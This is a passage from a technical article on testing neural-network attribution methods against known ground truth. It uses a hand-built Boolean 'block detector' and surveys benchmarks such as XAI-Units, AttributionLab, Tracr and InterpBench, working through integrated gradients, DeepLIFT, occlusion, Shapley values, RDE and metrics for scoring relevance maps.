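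Other Boolean functions can also be built as networks. Wäldchen and colleagues cite the general result that ReLU networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1 can emulate Boolean circuits of comparable width and depth. On binary inputs, NOT x is 1 − x, x₁ AND x₂ is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), x₁ OR x₂ is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and x₁ XOR x₂ is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their three-input function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃) becomes a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(1 − x₃), followed by the same capping step as in the block detector. The block detector's window units have a bias of −2, which is outside the permitted set, but combining two bits first and adding the third in another layer avoids it.

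The window unit also appears in image networks. To recognise one exact colour, *AttributionLab* uses three small subnetworks, one each for red, green and blue, that return 1 if their value matches. It then adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU.

### Training on the truth table

The alternative is to train a network on all 256 strings and their correct outputs until it makes no errors. These strings are all the possible binary inputs, so there is no need to hold some back, as one normally would, to check whether the network has merely memorised the rest.

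A perfect score on all 256 strings proves that the network computes the same Boolean function as the hand-built network. Sufficient sets, causal responsibility and Shapley values (with absent bits set to 0 or drawn at random) depend only on the outputs for these strings, so the ground truth is the same for both networks. A network that had learned only to check for five or more ones would get 48 strings wrong.

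However, a trained network usually returns a graded score that the tester rounds to 0 or 1. The perfect result shows only that every score is on the correct side of the cut-off. One network might score A at 0.6 and another at 0.99, and a method that measures changes in the score could give the two networks different maps.

The truth table also leaves open what happens between the binary points, where gradients come from. Suppose we replace the window units with

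hᵢ = ReLU(c(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₂ − 3) + 1),

where c is any number from 1 upwards. A full window still gives 1. With two ones or fewer, the quantity inside ReLU is at most 1 − c, so the unit gives 0. The truth table is therefore the same for every c, and c = 1 is the original network. But if the second bit of A falls slightly below 1, the output falls c times as fast as the bit does. Perfect accuracy thus sets no upper limit on the gradient.

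This affects integrated gradients. On its path from the all-zero string to A, the output stays at 0 until the ones reach two thirds of their full value if c = 1, or about 97% if c = 10. Neither network is more correct, because the block rule does not cover fractional bits. Gradients can be ambiguous even at binary inputs. With c = 1, D puts all six window units exactly at the corner of ReLU, where the slope depends on the direction of the change.

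The internal route is a further unknown. Another network for the same task could read the string from left to right and count the current run of ones, starting from r₀ = 0:

rₜ = ReLU(rₜ₋₁ + 9xₜ − 8)

A one raises the count by 1. A zero resets it, because the count before the last bit never exceeds 7. The counts are 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0 for A and 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 for D, so only A reaches 3. If the output step caps the sum of the values ReLU(rₜ − 2), this network gives the same output as the window network on every string. It passes information along a chain of up to eight units, while the window network processes all six windows in parallel. Layer-wise relevance propagation would therefore have to distribute its scores along different paths in the two networks.

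### The rule in the data and the rule in the model

The gap between the chosen function and the learned one can be much larger when the training data do not cover every combination of features. *AttributionLab* demonstrates this with only two training images. One contains a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The designers intended both objects in each image to count as evidence. The trained network classified both images correctly. When tested on the objects separately, it classified all the images with only the edge object correctly but just half of those with only the central object, which is no better than guessing, so it had ignored the centre. A faithful attribution map would mark only the edge object, but a benchmark based on the designers' intention would penalise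 that map for missing half the evidence.

The problem in this small experiment is a general one. Many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

Graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of connected points, face the same problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) identifies common pitfalls in generating synthetic data to test explanations of these models. Several patterns in a graph may each be enough to predict the label, and a trained model may use only one of them. Suppose a tester plants small house shapes, each a square with a triangle for a roof, in a larger graph and counts the whole house as the correct explanation. If the triangle alone predicts the label, the model might have learned to use only the triangle. As the title *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* indicates,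 comparing a model's explanations with the planted shape measures the wrong thing if the model relies on something else.

Training on the whole truth table rules out the worst version of this objection, a network that ignores a bit the function depends on. For any such bit, two strings differ only in that bit and have different outputs, so a network that ignored it would get one of them wrong. The objection still has some force for inputs with substitutes. On B, 01111000, one network could scan from the left, find the block at positions 2 to 4 and stop without using position 5, while another could add up all the full windows. Their outputs are the same on all 256 strings, so the tester cannot tell from the truth table which one was trained. Schwenke and Atzmueller allow for this by accepting any one of the smallest sets.

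Checking every string is impossible once the strings are long enough. A computer can easily check all of the roughly one million 20-bit strings, but a trained detector for 100-bit strings could be right on every string in a large random sample and still follow a slightly different rule.

### Two hand-built networks for one language

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* avoids these doubts by setting every weight by hand. Its four networks solve three tasks on strings of symbols. In the counting task, the network determines whether a string contains more a's than b's. Each a raises a single number in its memory and each b lowers it by the same amount, so a correct map should give the two letters scores of similar size and opposite sign. In the bracket task, the network predicts the next closing bracket. After "[([]" the answer is ")", and the map should highlight the round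 bracket that is still open. The third task is the search for ordered letter pairs mentioned earlier, using ab, bc, cd and dc.

Two of the networks solve the pairs task in different ways. One uses seven counters, four for the letters seen so far and three for letters that complete a pair. The other simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. At each step, this network clears everything from its memory except its current state and the latest letter.

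The two networks classify every string identically, but their relevance maps are very different. On the counter network, most methods marked letters that belong to a pair, although layer-wise relevance propagation missed the first letter of each pair because that letter does not itself raise a pair counter. On the automaton network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation marked only the last letter when explaining the predicted class.

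A deletion test measures the size of the effect by removing the highest-ranked letter, recomputing the map and repeating until no pair remains. The usual objection to deletion does not apply, because a string with a letter missing is still valid.

| Method | Share of string removed, counter network | Share of string removed, automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |
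| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients is almost optimal on one network and almost random on the other. It depends only on a network's outputs over the continuous input space, so the difference must come from the size of the scores or from how the networks behave between valid inputs. Someone who tested it on only one network would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

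The choice of weights also affected the results. LSTMs use smooth squashing functions that flatten out for large inputs. Hand-set weights often push these functions into the flat region to make the computation crisp. In the counter network for pairs, gradient times input produced only zeros when one scaling setting reached 8, whereas integrated gradients still produced nonzero scores at 64. In the bracket network, all three gradient-based methods produced only zeros.

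In the counting task, layer-wise relevance propagation assigned no relevance to an opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. Softening the weights reduced the share of these blank maps from 99.8% to 22% and kept accuracy at 100%. Softening them further removed nearly all the blanks but caused classification errors. Some of the failures therefore come from how sharply the builder made the network's units switch, and not only from the task. Across all four networks, the only results that fully matched expectations were those of gradient times input and integrated gradients on the counting task.

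### Unit tests for attribution methods

*XAI-Units* tests attribution methods on hand-built networks that each isolate one behaviour, much as a programmer's unit test checks one small part of a program. One network computes a weighted sum, another lets one input cancel a second, and a third depends on an input being 0, as a medical model might depend on a heart rate of zero. The package also trains ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

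One of these tests exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. In this test, some inputs add the same amount to every class score, so they cannot change the predicted probabilities and should receive no attribution. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network, gave these inputs large scores on the hand-built network, where the average error was 62.9. The average error on the trained network was only 0.002, so the fault could easily have gone unnoticed there. Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong point, and correcting this reduced the error on the hand-built network to 0.

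The Boolean networks in the package can represent any formula made of AND, OR and NOT, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Only single AND and OR units have ground-truth scores. These scores divide the change in output equally among the inputs that differ from a baseline, which is the all-false input when the output is true and the all-true input when the output is false.

For AND with both inputs true, each input gets 1, because the output changes by 2 and two inputs differ. For OR with both inputs true, each input also gets 1, although either would have been enough. This ground truth therefore cannot distinguish inputs that are both necessary from inputs that can substitute for each other. Causal responsibility can, since it gives each input 1 for AND but ½ for OR.

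*XAI-Units* offers no ground truth for general formulas because a baseline is difficult to define. Two-input XOR, for example, gives false for both the all-false and all-true strings. Both strings are possible baselines if the output to explain is true, but neither gives the opposite output if it is false.

The block detector does have suitable baselines, since the all-zero string gives 0 and the all-one string gives 1. For D, the recipe would correctly credit the 0s at positions 3 and 6. But for A, it would give a quarter of the change to each of the four 1s, including the irrelevant 1 at position 7. To produce a correct explanation, the recipe therefore needs a rule for deciding which differences mattered, as well as a baseline that reverses the output.

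### Compiled transformers

Writing weights by hand becomes laborious for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between positions, with small networks that process each position separately. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe Tracr, a compiler that produces the weights automatically. The user writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these two components, and Tracr translates the program into weights.

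A RASP program for the block detector could use attention to copy the two preceding bits to each position, test whether they and the position's own bit are all 1, and use attention again to average the results over the string. The average is above 0 exactly when the string contains a block.

Lindner and colleagues name gradient-based attribution among the methods that such models could test, but the best-developed uses since then have been in circuit discovery, the search for the internal components that carry out a computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compiled four programs, two of them for sorting, and compared its method's answers with the known circuits. The method scored a perfect 1.0 on all four, meaning it ranked every component in the circuit above every component outside it. This is a useful check, but it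 does not establish that the method would do as well on a learned model.

Compiled attention is also unusually sharp. In RASP, each position either attends to another or ignores it, while real transformers use graded weights. Tracr approximates this all-or-nothing attention by multiplying the attention scores by 100 before converting them to weights. The scores are then so extreme that a tiny change in the input barely changes the weights, so a gradient method would probably encounter the same flat regions as in the hand-built LSTMs. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) defines a more restricted variant of RASP that compiles exactly into transformers with ordinary graded attention.

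### Making known networks look learned

The standard objection to hand-built networks is that their weights look nothing like learned ones. In the block detector, every weight from a bit to a window unit is 0 or 1, and each unit has an obvious meaning. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most weights and activations in Tracr's models are zero, and that no two features share internal dimensions, whereas features in trained networks often do.

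To make their models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the internal representation into fewer dimensions. A program that calculates the share of x's so far worked as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 is a perfect match. It used a single number to represent the target position instead of a separate marker for each position. Even this limited training had changed how the network computed its output, so the program no longer described it exactly.

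Gupta and colleagues instead make the network's internal computation part of the training objective. They run the compiled network and a new network on the same input, then replace the value of one component in each with the value it would have on a different input. They train the new network to respond to the swap as the compiled one does. With this training alone, other components could still contribute to the output, so they also swap those components' values and penalise any change in the output. The 16 main models passed both checks on all validation examples, and their weights resembled those of normally trained networks much more closely than Tracr's did. One could train a block detector in the same way, with six hidden components standing for the six windows. The guarantee would cover the inputs in the task but not inputs with fractional values between 0 and 1.

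The collection contains 86 models, and the first results from it concern the models' components rather than their inputs. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping component activations, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that uses integrated gradients was competitive with the strongest of the other methods.

*XAI-Units* compares input attribution on hand-built and trained networks. On the networks in which one input cancels another, the mean squared error of integrated gradients was 0.175 for the hand-built network and 0.060 for the trained one. This is probably because the hand-built network routes each cancellation through a single unit, which goes to zero and cuts off the gradient, while the trained network spreads it over many units. Shapley sampling, which tries many combinations of inputs, had similar errors on both, at 0.055 and 0.068.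 Hand-built networks can therefore exaggerate a method's weakness. On most of the other tests, errors were higher on the trained networks, but those networks did not compute the intended functions exactly, so some of the error may come from inaccurate ground truth.

*AttributionLab* makes its hand-built image networks less tidy. They have conventional layers, and one network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights and biases. Some versions use irregular weights that still add up to the intended result. Others have extra channels that disturb the output whenever an unfamiliar colour appears, to imitate how trained networks behave erratically on unfamiliar data.

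However, its defence of hand-built tests is mainly logical. If supporters claim that a method is faithful for every network in a class, one failure on a network in that class refutes the claim, no matter how unusual the weights are. Passing the test does not prove the claim, and Lindner and colleagues likewise call results on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Supporters can still reply that they meant only trained networks. The tester then has to reproduce the failure on a network trained to make no errors on the truth table.

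## What each kind of method returns on the block detector

The window network for the block detector is small enough that most attribution methods can be calculated by hand. Each of its six units hᵢ returns 1 when its window is all ones, and the output is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − Σhᵢ). The slope of ReLU is undefined at zero, so the calculations here use 0 at that point, as common software libraries do.

The simpler methods give these results on the four example inputs. Positions that a cell does not mention score 0.

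| Method | A = 01110010 | B = 01111000 | C = 01111110 | D = 11011011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of y | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |
| Gradient of Σhᵢ | 1, 1, 1 at 2–4 | 1, 2, 2, 1 at 2–5 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 at 2–7 | all 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline all zeros | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 at 2–4 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 at 2–5 | 1/12, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4, 1/6, 1/12 at 2–7 | all 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline all ones | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | −1/2 at 3 and 6 |
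| Drop in y from setting one bit to 0 | 1 at 2, 3 and 4 | 1 at 3 and 4 | all 0 | all 0 |
| Drop in y from setting one bit to 1 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | −1 at 3 and 6 |

### A gradient that is always zero

The gradient of the output is zero on all 256 strings, even though the network classifies every one correctly. On A, Σhᵢ is exactly 1, so the input to the last ReLU is 0 and no gradient passes back through it. Longer runs of ones push Σhᵢ above the cap, which also blocks the gradient. On strings without a block, the last ReLU is open, but the window units are closed because no window has more than two ones.

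The failure on positive strings is called saturation, meaning that the output has stopped responding to the inputs that produced it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a two-input network that has the same kind of cap. Once the inputs add up to more than 1, the gradient is zero, and so is the product of the gradient and the input. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, the original rules of layer-wise relevance propagation give the same product up to a scaling factor, apart from adjustments for numerical stability.

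One way around the problem is to explain Σhᵢ instead of y. On A, only the unit for positions 2 to 4 is above its corner, so the gradient of Σhᵢ marks exactly {2, 3, 4}. On B and C, the gradient at each position equals the number of full windows that contain it. Tests on image classifiers often make a similar choice. Macdonald and colleagues, for example, explain the class score before it is converted into a probability. But Σhᵢ is a different quantity from the decision. It is 1 for A and 4 for C, although the decision is "contains a block" for both. Its gradient is also still zero on D.

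### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by starting from a baseline where the output has not yet risen. On the path from the all-zero string to A, the four inputs that equal 1 in A increase together from 0 to 1. When they reach α, the window at positions 2 to 4 sums to 3α, so its unit switches on at α = 2/3. From there to α = 1, the output has slope 1 in each of the three positions, so each gets 1/3. Position 7 gets 0 because the units for its windows never switch on.

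On B, two window units switch on at α = 2/3. Their sum grows twice as fast as either unit alone and reaches the cap at α = 5/6, so the gradient is nonzero on only a sixth of the path. Positions 2 and 5 each feed one unit and get an attribution of 1/6, while positions 3 and 4 each feed both units and get 1/3. The three highest-ranked positions are 3, 4 and either 2 or 5, and both choices are correct.

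This ranking can fail when a string contains two separate runs. For the nine-bit string 111101111, the method gives 1/6 to positions 2, 3, 7 and 8 and 1/12 to the other four 1s. Each score is a reasonable share of the credit, but no three of the top four positions form a block, so the highest-scoring positions do not contain an explanation.

With a baseline of all ones, integrated gradients gives every position in A a score of 0. Both ends of the path contain a block, so completeness requires the scores to sum to 0. Each score is 0 because positions 2 to 4 stay at 1 along the whole path and keep the output at its cap. For D, a baseline of all zeros fails. Positions 3 and 6, the two zeros that explain the decision, already have their baseline values, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula makes their scores 0 for any network. With a baseline of all ones, they get −1/2 each and the other positions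 get 0, which is correct.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example of the same problem. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, integrated gradients gives blood sugar no importance, although that level would be fatal. With a black baseline, the method likewise gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale in a photo.

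Papers disagree on how to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using an input that scores near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls zero the canonical choice, arbitrary but reasonable because many networks output almost zero for an all-zero input. The all-zero string meets this standard on the block detector, where it scores 0, but it is also an ordinary input with a definite answer, "no block", and its own explanation.

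Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue instead that a neutral input should lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class. Among strings with the same value b at every position, the block detector has one such point, b = 25/36 (about 0.69), where its output is 6(3b − 2) = ½. Integrated gradients gives the following scores from this baseline.

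| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.63 | −0.80 | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.61 | −2.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −2.08 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

This one baseline works for both decisions if the tester keeps the signs. Positions 2, 3 and 4 then have the highest scores on A, and positions 3 and 6 have the lowest on D. Taking absolute values would make the result for A wrong, because the zeros at positions 1 and 5 would outrank two members of the block. Morasso and colleagues instead search for a separate boundary point for each input, and their experiments use only synthetic data.

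Another option is to average over several baselines. The article on baselines points out that for images it is unclear which constant colours to include, but a bit has only two values. Averaging the all-zero and all-one results halves the scores in the table and gives a correct ranking on A, B, C and D. But it fails on 00000000, where positions 3, 4, 5 and 6 tie for the largest score although {3, 6} is the only pair among them that guarantees the output.

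The same article considers using the valid input farthest from the one being explained as the baseline. For a bit string, this is the string with every bit flipped. The scores for A are again 1/3 at positions 2 to 4. Flipping D gives 00100100, which also has no block, and every score is 0. A baseline can thus differ from the input at every position and still produce the same output.

### One function, two networks

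Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline but needs only one backward pass. Its Rescale rule gives each ReLU a multiplier equal to the change in its output divided by the change in its input. For B and a baseline of zeros, the input to each full window's unit rises by 3 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. The input to the last ReLU falls by 2 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. Position 2 acts through one full window and gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, while position 3 acts through two and gets 1/3. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as integrated gradients on all four inputs, with either constant baseline.

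The agreement depends on the network. The alternative network for the block detector scans from left to right and counts the current run of ones. On A, with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives 1/55 to position 2, 9/55 to position 3 and 45/55 to position 4. The last bit of the block gets most of the credit because, at each step, the new bit changes the counting unit's input by 9, while the count from earlier bits changes it by at most 2. The set {2, 3, 4} is still correct, but the shares depend on how the network counts.

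Sundararajan and colleagues consider this kind of difference a defect. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not. On A, integrated gradients gives 1/3 to each block position in both networks.

On B, however, the integrated gradients scores change from 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 to 11/42, 11/42, 11/42, 9/42 for the scanning network. This does not violate the axiom, because the two networks agree only on binary strings and the integration path passes through fractional inputs. A tester who has checked the whole truth table therefore cannot assume that integrated gradients has only one correct output.

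Numerical error can also make the scores wrong on the scanning network. Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough. On A, the scanning network's output rises only in the last 1/27 of the path. With 20 evenly spaced points, the only one in that stretch is the endpoint, where the output is already saturated, so every score is 0. The check they recommend would catch this error, because the scores should add up to 1.

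### Deleting one bit at a time

The simplest form of occlusion sets one bit at a time to 0 and records the drop in the output. It is correct on A, where removing any bit of the block destroys it and removing position 7 changes nothing. On B it marks only {3, 4}, the same insufficient set that the gate rule gave. On C it marks nothing, because a block remains after any single bit is removed. The map therefore marks fewer bits as the run gets longer, even though a longer run is stronger evidence for the decision.

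Contrastive explanations, which Huang and Marques-Silva describe, account for these failures. A contrastive explanation is a set of positions, none of them superfluous, whose values one can change to alter the decision while the rest stay fixed. B has three: {3}, {4} and {2, 5}. Single deletions can find {3} and {4} but never {2, 5}. C has six, each with two positions, such as {4, 5} and {3, 6}.

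Contrastive explanations and prime implicants determine each other. Each prime implicant is a minimal set that contains at least one position from every contrastive explanation. For B, such a set must contain 3, 4 and either 2 or 5, so the prime implicants are {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. Occlusion would therefore provide enough information if it tried all the necessary combinations of deletions, but their number grows quickly. With single deletions, it finds a complete explanation only for the 56 of 107 positive strings that have exactly one full window.

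Negative decisions require a different filler, because setting single bits of D to 0 changes nothing. Setting single bits to 1 instead marks exactly the right pair.

### Shapley values and the stray one

With absent bits set to 0, the Shapley values for A are 1/3 at positions 2 to 4 and 0 elsewhere. With absent bits drawn at random, the exact values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
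|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.051 | 0.250 | 0.307 | 0.248 | −0.088 | −0.081 | 0.031 | −0.033 |
| D | 0.021 | 0.044 | −0.332 | 0.058 | 0.058 | −0.332 | 0.044 | 0.021 |

The block positions clearly score highest for A, and the two decisive zeros stand out for D. But position 7 of A gets 0.031, even though it lies outside the only prime implicant. When no other bit is known, learning that position 7 is 1 raises the probability of a block from 107/256 to 134/256. Once positions 2, 3 and 4 are known, learning position 7 doesn't change the probability.

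Like the score of the irrelevant fourth bit in the earlier four-bit example, this credit correctly measures an average effect but does not show that position 7 helps guarantee the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the rule for absent features, which it calls the value function, is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley method. A supports this view, because changing only that rule removes the credit for position 7.

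The SHAP software introduces separate calculation errors because it approximates the exact values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with the exact ones for 3,200 decisions by small Boolean classifiers. Only 113 of the SHAP rankings ordered every pair of features correctly.

### Rate-Distortion Explanations

Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE) looks for scores sᵢ between 0 and 1 and mixes the input with random noise n accordingly:

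zᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ

It then minimises

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁, where D(s) = ½(Φ(x) − E[Φ(z)])² + ½Var[Φ(z)].

Here Φ is the network's output and ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the scores. The first term of D(s) penalises a shift in the average output, and the second penalises variation around that average.

Macdonald and colleagues estimate both terms by passing means and variances through the network. An input has mean sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)E[nᵢ] and variance (1 − sᵢ)²Var[nᵢ]. A layer's weighted sums transform these in the usual way. At a ReLU, the normal approximation for an incoming value with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives an output with mean

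σf(μ/σ) + μF(μ/σ),

where f is the density of the standard normal distribution and F is its cumulative distribution function. A similar formula gives the variance. The simpler version ignores correlations between units, while a more expensive one approximates them.

This approximation can be rough on the block detector. When all the scores are 0, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The value inside a window unit then has mean −½ and variance ¾, and the formula gives an average output of 0.152 instead of 1/8. The error grows at the next step because overlapping windows tend to fill together. The estimate for the final output is 0.62 without correlations and 0.57 with the approximate correlations, but the true value is 107/256, or about 0.42. A sum of three bits is far from normally distributed, whereas units in image networks often add up many more inputs. If RDE fails on a short string,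 the tester should repeat the search with exact distortions before attributing the failure to the objective.

The penalty λ causes a different difficulty. For A, with scores restricted to 0 and 1, the smallest possible distortions with zero, one, two and three fixed positions are 0.291, 0.207, 0.102 and 0. The best choice is therefore the whole block if λ is below about 0.097, and the empty set if it is above. No value of λ returns the best single position or the best pair. Macdonald and colleagues tuned λ on one image from each dataset and used 0.05 for colour photographs, which would return the whole block here, and 0.5 for handwritten digits, which would return nothing.

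In the later variant, where the user sets the number of features k, Macdonald and colleagues minimise D(s) subject to ‖s‖₁ ≤ k, so the best pair for A becomes a possible answer. They solve this with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Each step finds the k positions where a higher score would reduce the distortion fastest, gives them a target score of 1 and all others a target of 0, and moves the scores part of the way towards those targets. This keeps the scores within the limit, so unlike ordinary gradient descent, the algorithm doesn't need to project them back.

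On A with k = 3 and starting scores of 0, the first step chooses positions 3 and 4, which each belong to three windows, and either position 2 or position 7. Positions 2 and 7 are mirror images, so they have equal slopes at this point. The tie breaks once positions 3 and 4 have some weight because, of the two, only position 2 can complete a block with them.

A further variant searches for the order of the inputs that minimises the average distortion from fixing the top one, the top two and so on up to the top d − 1 positions. For A, this is 3, 2, 4, as found earlier, followed by the other positions in any order. To make the search continuous, the method replaces the exact ordering with a d × d table of weights in which every row and column adds up to 1. This table has 64 entries for eight bits and more than 600,000 for a digit image. It was too large for colour photographs with 150,528 inputs,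 so Macdonald and colleagues instead averaged the maps for several values of k.

The ordering variant had the best overall result on handwritten digits in a test that fixes pixels in order of relevance and measures the distortion. The variant minimises almost exactly what this test measures, so the result is stronger evidence that the optimisation works than that the explanations are better by an independent measure.

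### XOR and interactions

With XOR, a single bit of a block no longer helps predict the output by itself. At (1, 0), fixing only one bit leaves the expected output at ½, the same as fixing neither. A first-order score, which measures the average effect of one bit while the others are random, is therefore 0 for both. The best linear fit to the four rows of the truth table is the constant ½, so a linear surrogate like LIME's also gives both bits a coefficient of 0 if it weights the rows equally.

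Other one-at-a-time methods do better, though not consistently. Flipping either bit always changes the output, so a flip test marks both. In the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the gradient marks both bits at (1, 0) and neither at (1, 1). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros credits only the first bit at (1, 0), because the second equals its baseline value.

RDE can get stuck on this network. With the input (1, 0), coin-toss noise and the exact distortion, gradient descent in small steps settles at scores of 1/3 and a distortion of 1/6, even with no penalty on the scores. Both scores start at 0.2, as in the original experiments. Scores of 1 would reduce the distortion to 0, but the distortion would have to rise first. The map still scores the two bits equally, but it doesn't show that fixing both would determine the output.

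Shapley values with random filling give each bit of XOR ¼ at (1, 0), a fair division of the rise from ½ to 1. The function (x₁ + 1 − x₂)/2 gets the same values at the same input, although its two bits act independently. Scores for individual bits cannot distinguish these cases. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients similarly does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

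A pairwise interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects:

v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(neither),

where v is the expected output when those inputs are known. For XOR it is 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½. For the independent function it is 1 − ¾ − ¾ + ½ = 0. With more inputs, one can average this difference over the possible sets of other known inputs, much as the Shapley value does for single inputs.

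With absent bits set to 0, this average is 2/3 for the middle pair (positions 3 and 4 of B), 1/6 for each pair of one middle and one end position, and −1/3 for the end pair (positions 2 and 5). The negative score means that the two ends of the run are substitutes, which could not be determined from the single-bit scores.

Interactions can also explain why a relevant input gets a Shapley value of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva use the function (x₁ AND x₂) OR ((NOT x₁) AND x₃), in which x₁ selects whether the output copies x₂ or x₃. At (1, 1, 1), the prime implicants are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so x₁ is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0. Its interaction with x₂ is ¼ and its interaction with x₃ is −¼. Knowing that x₁ is 1 makes x₂ more informative and x₃ useless, and these two effects cancel in the Shapley value of x₁.

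Pairwise scores are not enough to explain some functions. In the XOR of three bits, the average output stays at ½ when two bits are known and the third is random, so every pair scores 0. Averaging in the cases where the third bit is known gives every pair ¼, but three separate pairwise interactions could produce the same scores. Eight bits have 28 pairs and 255 nonempty subsets, and a digit image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs alone.

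## Turning a relevance map into a score

For the block detector, the ground truth for a decision is a set of positions, while an attribution method returns a list of real numbers. A tester needs a rule for comparing them, and different rules can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Take input A, 01110010, whose only smallest sufficient set is {2, 3, 4}, and two invented maps whose scores each add up to 1:

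| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sharp map | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Flat map | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The sharp map assigns almost all the relevance to two block positions, but it ranks the stray one at position 7 above position 4, which is in the block. The flat map ranks the whole block first, but it assigns each position outside the block more than half as much relevance as a block position.

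### Counting hits at the top

The strictest rule is exact top-k overlap. The tester takes the k highest-ranked positions, where k is the size of the true set, and gives the map 1 if they match that set exactly and 0 otherwise. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues write that the Boolean test in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* reports how often maps meet this standard. The flat map gets 1, while the sharp map gets 0, the same score as a map that missed the block entirely.

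Precision and recall give partial credit. Precision is the share of the marked positions that belong to the true set, and recall is the share of the true set that the map marks. If the map marks exactly k positions, where k is the size of the true set, the two are equal, and the sharp map gets 2/3 for both. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses this shared value to score maps for text classifiers trained to rely on planted words, with k = 1 or 2 depending on how many words decide the label. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls the same quantity relevance rank accuracy.

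The Jaccard index divides the number of positions in both the top k and the true set by the number in at least one of them. The sharp map's top three and the true set share two positions and cover four in total, so the map scores 0.5. On a single input, the index ranks maps in the same order as precision at the same k, but over several inputs it can separate methods with equal average precision. A method that always finds two of the three block bits and one that alternates between finding three and finding one both have an average precision of 2/3, but their average Jaccard scores are 0.5 and 0.6.

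All of this assumes that the tester sets k to the true size, which a user of the method would not know. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2023) marks the top 25% of features instead. On eight bits that is two positions, which is the right number for D, but in A the tester could find only two thirds of the block, even with a perfect map. A cut-off on the scores is also difficult, because methods use different scales. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) rescales each map to between 0 and 1 and keeps scores above 0.8. This cut-off keeps only positions 2 and 3 of the flat map if the tester rescales it so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1, whereas it keeps the whole block if the tester divides by the highest score.

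Rank measures use the entire order, so they don't require a choice of k. Bastings and colleagues report how far down the ranking one must go to find every true feature. This depth is three for the flat map and four for the sharp one. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares maps with human annotations using average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where true positions appear. In the sharp map these ranks are 1, 2 and 4, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 ≈ 0.92.

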